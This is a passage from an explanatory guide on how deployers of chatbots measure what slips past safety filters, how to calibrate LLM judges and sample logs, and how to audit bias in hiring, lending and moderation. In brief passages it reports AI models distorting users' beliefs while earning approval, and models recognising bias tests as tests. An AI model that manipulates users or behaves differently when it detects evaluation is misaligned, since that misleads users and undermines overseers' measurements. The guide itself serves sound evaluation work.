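Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only on average across the samples the company might have drawn. With only 100 emails, BERT's false alarm rate averaged 0.6% but varied widely from sample to sample, so Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson method, which chooses a position in the sorted list that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with high probability. The paper's own fire alarm controls the miss rate instead, which would suit self-harm better but requires a sample of violations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, staff would have to read about 100,000 random replies to find 100 violations.

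### How many flags people can review

If one reviewer can judge 200 replies a day, the homework helper would need about 240 reviewers to check every flag from Llama Guard 3 at its benchmark rates. Ten reviewers can check only 2,000 flags a day, which limits the false alarm rate to about 0.2% regardless of the threshold the cost rule gives. Small errors in the estimated false alarm rate also matter. In an example from Bista and colleagues, a security team receives 50,000 emails a day, and a false alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1% means reviewing about 750 wrongly flagged emails instead of 500.

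*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers under limits on the share of safe items each could flag. At a limit of 5%, the paper's own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, caught 46.6%, although the two had almost the same F1 at their default settings. At a limit of 10%, the general model caught 87.3%. Its scores cluster near 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter limit makes it miss many more violations.

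The comparison comes from the classifier's developers and uses their own test. A 5% limit on false alarms is still far too loose for the homework helper, since it would allow about 50,000 a day. A classifier that does best at 5% may not do best at 0.2%, so the company should compare candidates at the false-alarm rate its staff can handle.

Automatic actions can have a lower threshold than human review because they don't take up reviewers' time. The homework helper can show a helpline number at a probability of 0.2% and send the conversation to a person only at a much higher one. The company should score each case in the review queue by multiplying the probability of a violation by the harm a miss would cause, and put the highest scores first. A 3% chance of encouraging suicide would then come before a 90% chance of a swear word. If reviewers always take the top 2,000, their workload will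 look the same on a day when violations double. The company should also record the lowest score reviewed each day, because a rise means that reviewers are leaving higher-scoring cases unread.

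## How can a deployer find out what gets past the filter?

Suppose the homework helper's filter blocks 700 replies one Monday and 1,400 the next. The company may have installed a better classifier or lowered the threshold for blocking, or exams may have changed what students ask for. The count could double because a better classifier is making students safer, or because harmful requests have risen, which may put students at more risk.

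The company needs to know how common violations are among the replies that students received. In the earlier example, Llama Guard 3 caught 655 of 1,000 violations a day. If the company blocks every flagged reply, the other 345 violations are among about 951,000 delivered replies, a prevalence of 0.036%. But that figure depends on an assumed prevalence of 0.1% before filtering. A real company can learn the prevalence among delivered replies only by examining replies that its filter let through.

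When many people see the same item, the number of views matters more than the number of items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views that went to content that broke its rules, so a picture with a thousand views counts a thousand times. A private chat reply usually has one reader, so the homework helper can count replies.

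### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to pick delivered replies at random and have trained staff label them. Suppose staff read 3,000 and find no violations. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The deployer can't confidently rule out rates just under 0.1%, which would mean almost 1,000 violations per million replies. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* replies contains no violations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

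A sample of 100,000 replies lowers the limit to 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure for its own samples at OpenAI. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample that size will narrow the estimate to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. But one reviewer reading 200 replies a day would need 500 working days to finish it.

### Sampling by score

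Staff can find more violations for the same effort by reading more of the replies that the classifier scores as risky. For example, the company could rank a million delivered replies by risk score and sample the top 10,000 much more heavily than the rest.

| | Replies | Read by staff | Violations found | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,650–2,350 |
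| All others | 990,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 330 | 8–1,840 |

The estimate is 2,330 violations per million replies, or about 0.23%. A simple random sample of 3,500 replies would contain only about eight violations, too few to show much about what kinds of harm get through.

The lower band contributes a seventh of the estimate but most of the uncertainty. Its 330 violations are extrapolated from the single violation that staff found in 3,000 replies. If they had found two, the figure would be 660, and if they had found none, it would be zero. A company could save money by reading only high-scoring replies, but it would never discover the classifier's worst mistakes, which are the violations it scores as safe.

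Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Each selected item counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so an item ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. A small minimum ensures even the lowest-scoring items can be picked. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

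Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their scores narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the margin almost three times as wide, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. A less accurate classifier also widened the margin but did not noticeably bias the estimate, so a company can replace its classifier and still compare new figures with past ones.

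### Correcting an LLM judge

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, far more than people could read, so a language model does most of the labelling. But language models make mistakes, and when real violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them.

A standard correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate. The correction is

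true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of delivered replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is then 0.002/0.89, or about 0.22%, so more than four-fifths of the flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 0.988 instead, the estimate falls to zero, and if it is 0.992, the estimate doubles to 0.45%.

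The company therefore has to know the judge's specificity very precisely. If people label 1,000 acceptable replies and the judge wrongly flags ten, the margin of error on its false alarm rate is about 0.6 percentage points either way. The real rate could easily be 1.2%, in which case false alarms alone would account for every flag. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled replies.

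Reading a random sample of the flagged replies would take people less work. If 17% of 500 flagged replies turn out to be violations, the judge has correctly flagged about 0.20% of all replies, give or take 0.04 percentage points. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an overall violation rate of 0.22%, the same as before. The main risk is now an error in the sensitivity, because if the sensitivity were really 0.50, the true rate would be about 0.4%. To check the sensitivity, people would have to look for violations among the replies that the judge passed, which are in the lower band of the score table.

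Pinterest applies the correction when the judge's false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the judge's results and people's approaches the smallest change the measurement can reliably detect. Because false alarms tend to push a low rate upwards, Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same items and sent the most influential ones to experts. Most false alarms are borderline cases and they are rarely harmless content, so an inflated figure can still reflect a worse experience for users.

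### When the correction fails

Most recent work on this correction concerns the accuracy of models, where the rates are much higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be good enough for comparing two chatbots' exam results, but it is useless for estimating a violation rate of 0.2%. The paper's variance formula multiplies the uncertainty in sensitivity by the square of the true rate, so when violations are rare, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable replies.

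Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that corrects the judge's flagged rate directly, without estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the company subtracts the judge's average overstatement from the overall flagged rate. If the judge flags 1.1% of the sample and people find violations in 0.2%, the overstatement is 0.9 points, so an overall flagged rate of 1.2% becomes 0.3%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this gives tighter estimates than the older formula. Lee and colleagues reply that it can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix from live traffic, whereas the older formula still works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

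Those error rates can change with the model that the judge is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the same subject, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence. A company that updates its model but keeps the old correction could likewise conclude that violations had fallen when they had risen, so people should label a fresh sample after each update.

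A good score on Fiedler's measure doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate when violations are rare. The homework helper's judge scores 0.89, yet its estimate moves from 0.22% to zero with a tiny change in specificity. Even a judge that catches all 20 violations in a test could have a true sensitivity as low as 86%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) carries this uncertainty into the final estimate instead of treating the sensitivity as exactly 100%.

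No correction helps if the system flags nothing. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. Human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated check failed none of the conversations.

The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about orders and carts under brand voice. It did the same with a type of test in which a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed an order. The pass-or-fail check ignored these scores and used only crashes and a few fixed rules. The conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult,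 and a single analyst reviewed the batch of 100, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other applications. But any application could have a pass-or-fail check that ignores its judge's scores.

### Reports from users

User reports cost little and can reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to look for. They are a poor measure of how common harmful content is, because people seldom report content they asked for. A student who asks for a cruel message about a classmate is unlikely to report it, and the classmate never sees the conversation. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

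Many users also don't react when something goes wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A language model judged that about 63,000 contained a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain, but about half of the failures in longer conversations were also invisible. The study excluded explicit and adversarial conversations, so these were mainly failures of quality. Users would probably complain even less about harmful replies that they wanted.

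A deployer that measures safety by user approval can count risky conversations as successes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or taking over personal decisions. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

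A change in the user's tone may be more informative. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. This helps reviewers decide what to read, but if one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation overall, about 998 in 1,000 of the conversations with worsening mood would still contain none. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework mostly by Google staff, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) likewise consider complaints and reports of serious events unlikely to be enough on their own.

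### Test prompts, red teams and outside researchers

A deployer can regularly send its live application test prompts that should trigger the filter. If the homework helper sends 200 of these a night and the system suddenly flags none, staff will know by morning that something has broken. Test prompts would have exposed the fault in the coffee brand's ordering assistant. They also give a buyer some direct evidence about a monitoring tool, which matters because Naveed and colleagues found so few evaluations in live production.

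Planted prompts can't measure prevalence, because the company chooses them. They can also mislead about whether harm is rising or falling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts with rates in live ChatGPT traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the tests but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in live use. Across the 13 cases where a live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction correctly in only seven, about the number expected by chance.

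Williams and colleagues did better by replaying real conversations. They took openings from the previous model's traffic, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the result. This predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. A deployer with its own logs could do the same before accepting a model update. The predicted rates were less reliable. One was 21 times too low, and over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4 the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

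In a red-team exercise, people try to make an application misbehave. They can find a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a random sample of one million would probably miss. But the number of failures they find depends on their skill and how long they try, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use.

Outside researchers rarely have access to live traffic. To test whether public data could replace it, Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. For recent models, the rates of unwanted behaviour estimated this way were within a factor of about three of the live rates on average, though an individual estimate could be off by a factor of ten. Errors were far larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly covers. WildChat also predates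 these models by years and comes from a general chatbot, so it would be a poor guide to a homework helper for twelve-year-olds.

### Published rates

Few companies publish how often their live applications produce forbidden content. Pinterest, for example, keeps its absolute rates confidential. The figures from Williams and colleagues are an exception and cover about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

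| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The self-harm row counts forbidden replies, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figure for users who express suicidal intent. All the rates come from a language model's grades, and Williams and colleagues did not correct them for its errors. A false alarm rate of 0.004% would be enough to produce every self-harm case in the GPT-5.4 column. Rates often varied more during a single model's life than from one model to the next, so a small difference between models may not be due to the models themselves.

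Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. They rated the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

### Privacy

All these methods require someone or something to read private conversations, and users of a homework helper or pharmacy chatbot may reveal things they have told nobody else. A company can protect them by deleting logs quickly, removing identifying details, or letting staff see only summaries, but each of these makes it harder to measure what gets past the filter.

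If the company deletes logs after 30 days, it has to draw and label its sample before then. It can keep the label, the sampling weight and the policy version without keeping the text, but then nobody can relabel old replies when the policy changes to see whether a trend is real. As a compromise, the company can keep the text of a small sample for longer and let only a few people open it.

Automatic redaction can remove the evidence of a violation. If a delivery company's chatbot reveals another customer's home address, and software strips addresses from the log, the reviewer will see a harmless reply. A judge should therefore check for leaks of private data before redaction and store only its verdict.

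Anthropic's Clio lets researchers study conversations in aggregate. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, language models rated the conversations and grouped descriptions of similar behaviour, and the researchers read summaries of the groups. One summary described users who repeatedly asked for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Grouping conversations this way can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to list. But researchers can't check whether the model rated a conversation correctly if they can't open it. To measure the model's errors, they need a second set of conversations from users who have given permission for them to be read.

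Relying on users' permission introduces its own bias. Williams and colleagues studied only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and conversations with attachments. People may well choose a temporary chat when the subject is sensitive, so the published rates could be too low for the harms that matter most.

### The strain on reviewers

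People still have to read the replies used to calibrate the judge. Sampling by score saves labour but concentrates the unpleasant material. In the earlier example, staff would see about 100 violations in 3,500 replies instead of about eight. Having several people label each item to settle disagreements multiplies the exposure. Pinterest, for instance, checks its judge against the majority vote of three people.

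Dobi and colleagues argue that using a language model for bulk labelling reduces this burden. They say trained professionals do the remaining checks under "established wellness safeguards", but don't describe the safeguards or report how the reviewers are doing. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

Even a small company can help protect its reviewers by mixing high-scoring replies with ordinary ones, limiting the hours anyone spends on the worst categories, letting reviewers skip an item without giving a reason, and paying for counselling. It should record skipped items as unlabelled, because if it counts them as acceptable, the estimate of harmful replies will leave out the most disturbing ones.

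## How is bias measured in a live application?

A deployer can find most unequal treatment only by comparing the replies that different people receive, though a few biased replies are obvious on their own, such as one that insults a nationality. If a letting agency's assistant tells an applicant named Mohammed that a flat has gone, the reply contains nothing for a moderation classifier to flag, even if the assistant would have offered the flat to an applicant named Martin.

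### Paired prompts

The most direct comparison uses paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail that signals a person's group. The agency could copy a real enquiry, put "Mohammed" on one copy and "Martin" on the other, send both to the assistant and record which gets a viewing. It should repeat this with many enquiries and names, because any single name also suggests an age and a social class. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications to employers, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

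Suppose the agency runs 1,000 pairs, and in 60 of them only one applicant gets a viewing. If the name made no difference, each applicant should get the viewing in about 30 of those 60. If Martin gets it in 45 and Mohammed in 15, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 tests. This comparison, called McNemar's test, ignores the other 940 pairs because both applicants got the same result.

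The 60 differing pairs are not evidence of bias by themselves, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests of medical AI agents in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs led to a different action, depending on the model. The agency should also send some enquiries twice under the same name, to measure how often the answers differ when the name stays the same.

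Also testing a version with no name can reveal effects that a comparison of only men's and women's names might miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a test of AI résumé screening, one model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Another model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none.

### How many replies a comparison needs

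Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the agency suspects that its assistant wrongly refuses 1% of enquiries from one group and 1.5% from another. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies it needs from each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The expression in square brackets comes to about 0.0247 and the squared gap to 0.000025, so the agency needs about 7,700 replies per group. With 100 enquiries a day from each group, collecting them would take two and a half months, and someone would have to judge which refusals were wrong.

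Paired prompts need fewer replies because both copies contain the same enquiry. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses both copies in 0.9% of pairs, only the first group's copy in 0.1%, and only the second group's in 0.6%. The wrongful refusal rates are again 1% and 1.5%, but about 2,200 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

Both calculations are for a single comparison. A company that compares many groups on many tasks should expect about one comparison in 20 to look significant by chance, so it has to require stronger evidence for each one.

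### Fairness to the user

Bias tests in hiring and lending concern people whom an AI judges on someone else's behalf. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied fairness to the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the first message from each of about 1.1 million real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of one of four racial groups.

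GPT-4o then read pairs of replies to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The replies were not labelled by gender, so it had to infer which would go to whom. In an earlier version with labels, it had called nearly any difference harmful, even after the researchers swapped the labels.

Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. A request for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones.

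On random English messages, the resulting rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, which an overall average would have hidden. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race.

The findings on race are less certain because the judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white users, and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. The study also covered only names and first messages, so it could not detect poorer replies to people who write differently. OpenAI still includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

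A deployer that copies the method should pass names to the model the same way its application does. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's written instructions.

### Hiring

In hiring, newer models often show the opposite racial bias from older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. An employer that looked only for bias against minorities would have cleared all 13, though Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unfair.

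In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no clear bias. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They can't rule out small effects, and their estimates for ranking applicants were less precise in lending and triage than in hiring. They took their profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents and found that 4 of 34 differences remained significant after correction.

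Vohra and Ravikiran also showed how a test can fail. When they asked the models to rank four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about racial bias. A more informative version used applications of varying quality and assigned each race to strong and weak ones equally often. In that version, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of a name, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Employers should shuffle the order of candidates in any case.

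The result can also depend on which output the company examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions with the same work history. Men's versions got estimates 1% to 2.8% higher on average, whereas most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured women for callbacks. Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the men's versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". The name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect of their own.

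Names are only one way to signal a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier chat history or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. In about a third of cases, the result from a single signal would have contradicted the result from the majority of signals. Results for dialect differed from the others most often, perhaps because dialect changes the wording of the request. Deployers should therefore test several signals that their users actually give and report each result separately.

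### Lending and medicine

The largest recent gaps come from mortgage lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They presented each one twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. Llama 3.1 8B denied about 55% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly white.

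Mistral 7B denied nearly equal shares of each group's applications, so comparing only its decisions would not have revealed bias. But when it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason in 51% of cases for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 8% for the white one. An applicant can't fix or dispute "other", so a lender should log and compare the reasons as well as the decisions.

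Instructions to be fair were unreliable. Telling Llama to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The four models tested were small and had no credit scores to use, and the prompt stated each neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a lender could leave out. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the gaps in a real lending system.

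Young and Matthews found far less bias in medicine. They described patients in pain to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying only race and sex, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, about 69 would have looked significant by chance. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker because one of the two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

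The choice of model and settings mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies, depending on that choice. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage that found harmful changes in priority for homeless patients and those with a psychiatric history, but not for race or language. A hospital that tested only race and sex would miss these changes.

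### Comparing real users

Paired prompts cover only the situations their writers thought of. To learn how an application treats its actual users, a deployer has to compare outcomes across groups, such as how often each group gets a viewing, a refusal or a wrong answer.

These comparisons can mislead because groups ask for different things. If applicants from one group mostly enquire about cheap flats, which go quickly, even an impartial assistant will offer them fewer viewings. Vohra and Ravikiran found this problem in one part of their study, where Black applicants seemed to suffer a penalty of 0.32 that shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications. The agency should therefore compare applicants who first asked for similar flats. Comparing only within a price range would hide the bias if the assistant itself steers one group towards cheaper flats.

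Language is the easiest grouping to start with because it can be identified from the message. For each language, the deployer can count refusals and have a speaker check a random sample of replies for errors. The deployer should separate justified refusals from mistaken ones, since a higher total might only mean that one group makes more prohibited requests.

Measuring dialect bias takes more work. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, using only the ordinary app. They used software based on linguists' records to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Appalachian English. They then put letters in lower case, removed punctuation and introduced typos, producing 720 prompts in all.

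Rufus gave worse answers to the dialect versions, and typos widened the gap. It gave the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?" Automatically rewritten questions may not match how shoppers type, so Harvey and colleagues prefer questions from real speakers where a company can get them. They also point out that a good answer depends on the application, since a homework helper may be right to withhold an answer that a shop assistant should give.

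Bias can also harm people who don't use the application, such as call-centre staff whose work it grades. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes paired tests for this kind of software, which change "John" to "Sathya" in an otherwise identical transcript.

### Bias in the moderation layer

A moderation classifier can treat groups unequally even when the main model doesn't. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers learned this from people's labels, and people labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when told the dialect. Harvey and colleagues add that developers use such filters to clean training data. This removes text by and about minorities,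 which can leave later models worse at understanding it.

Classifiers also tend to block text that merely mentions a minority, such as a student's question about the history of gay rights. The test by Sabadin and colleagues found high false alarm rates in newer classifiers built on language models, which still have trouble telling a mention from an attack. These errors can block messages from victims of abuse, who often quote hateful remarks when they ask for help. Probes may not avoid the problem. Khatri and colleagues warn that probes could over-moderate some styles of language, but they did not measure this.

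A small gap in false alarm rates affects regular users more because each message is another chance of a wrongful block. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of messages in one dialect and 2% in another, a student who sends 20 messages a month has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block that month in the first dialect and 33% in the second. A deployer can run paired tests on the classifier alone, which takes little compute because the main model doesn't have to generate replies. It could send the same harmless request in two dialects, or as "I'm a Muslim student" and "I'm a Christian student", and compare how often the classifier flags each version.

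It should also compare miss rates on abusive messages aimed at different groups, because a low false alarm rate can hide poor protection, as it did for Hindi speakers.

### When the deployer doesn't know its users' groups

Few applications ask users for their ethnicity or religion, and European data protection law restricts recording such details. Both are "special categories of personal data" under that law, as are health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not age or sex.

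Guessing users' race or ethnicity is a poor substitute for having that data. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to infer users' race, and GPT-5.2 identified users as Black from typically Black names in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. From chat history, every model did so in less than 2% of cases. Wrong guesses also shrink the measured gap between groups. If the agency assigned 20% of each group to the other, refusal rates of 1% and 1.5% would be measured as 1.1% and 1.4%, and detecting the difference would take about 21,500 replies per group instead of 7,700. A guess about someone's ethnicity may itself count as sensitive data.

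The European Union eased the restriction with Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

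To meet the conditions, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Paired prompts use invented people, so the agency would probably have to try them first and explain what they couldn't reveal. The company must also limit reuse of the data, use measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It should therefore decide in advance which totals it needs to follow the trend.

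No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would stop the agency from sending the data to an outside auditor or to an LLM judge on another company's servers, so the agency should take legal advice before doing either. Other data protection law still applies, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that Article 4a permits this work but does not require it. The article also does not oblige users to answer. The agency could invite applicants to state their ethnicity in a separate, voluntary survey, but applicants who expect discrimination may be less willing to reply.

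### Rival definitions of fairness

Even with perfect data, a company has to decide which measure it wants to be equal across groups. Suppose a classifier has the same error rates for two groups of users, but 1% of one group's messages violate the policy and 2% of the other's do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 1% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
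| Share of messages flagged | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 45% | 62% |

The classifier is fair if fairness means equal error rates. It is unfair to group B if fairness means flagging an equal share of each group's messages. It is unfair to group A if fairness means that flags are equally likely to be correct for both groups, because group A's flags are more often wrong. No threshold can satisfy all three definitions while prevalence differs between the groups and the classifier makes mistakes.

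Equal error rates are usually the best aim for a moderation layer, because error rates measure the wrongful blocks and missed abuse that people experience. But measuring them accurately requires correct labels. If reviewers are too quick to call one dialect offensive, as in the study by Sap and colleagues, group B's higher prevalence may be a result of mislabeling.

Paired prompts imply another definition of fairness, that changing a person's group should not change the reply. This definition suits rental housing and lending but is too strict for some uses. Eloundou and colleagues found that a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is harmful.

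Published bias scores are not enough to decide which model to buy. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found that the tests could detect bias but disagreed on which models were most biased. A deployer would do better to build one test from its own users' requests and run it on every model it is considering.

### Political slant

Political slant is harder still to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 500 prompts, using criteria from its rulebook for model behaviour, and reported a 30% reduction in political bias, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. The company calls political bias an open research problem with no agreed definition. Since OpenAI wrote the rulebook and ran the test, the result mainly shows that GPT-5 follows OpenAI's idea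 of neutrality more closely.

To adapt paired prompts to this problem, the makers of the homework helper could ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and then the best case against it, and compare the length, caveats and refusals. Reviewers with different politics should grade the essays without seeing each other's scores. This works for questions of value, but if one student asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another for evidence that they don't, two equally persuasive essays would be a failure.

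## How is harm detected when it builds up over a conversation?

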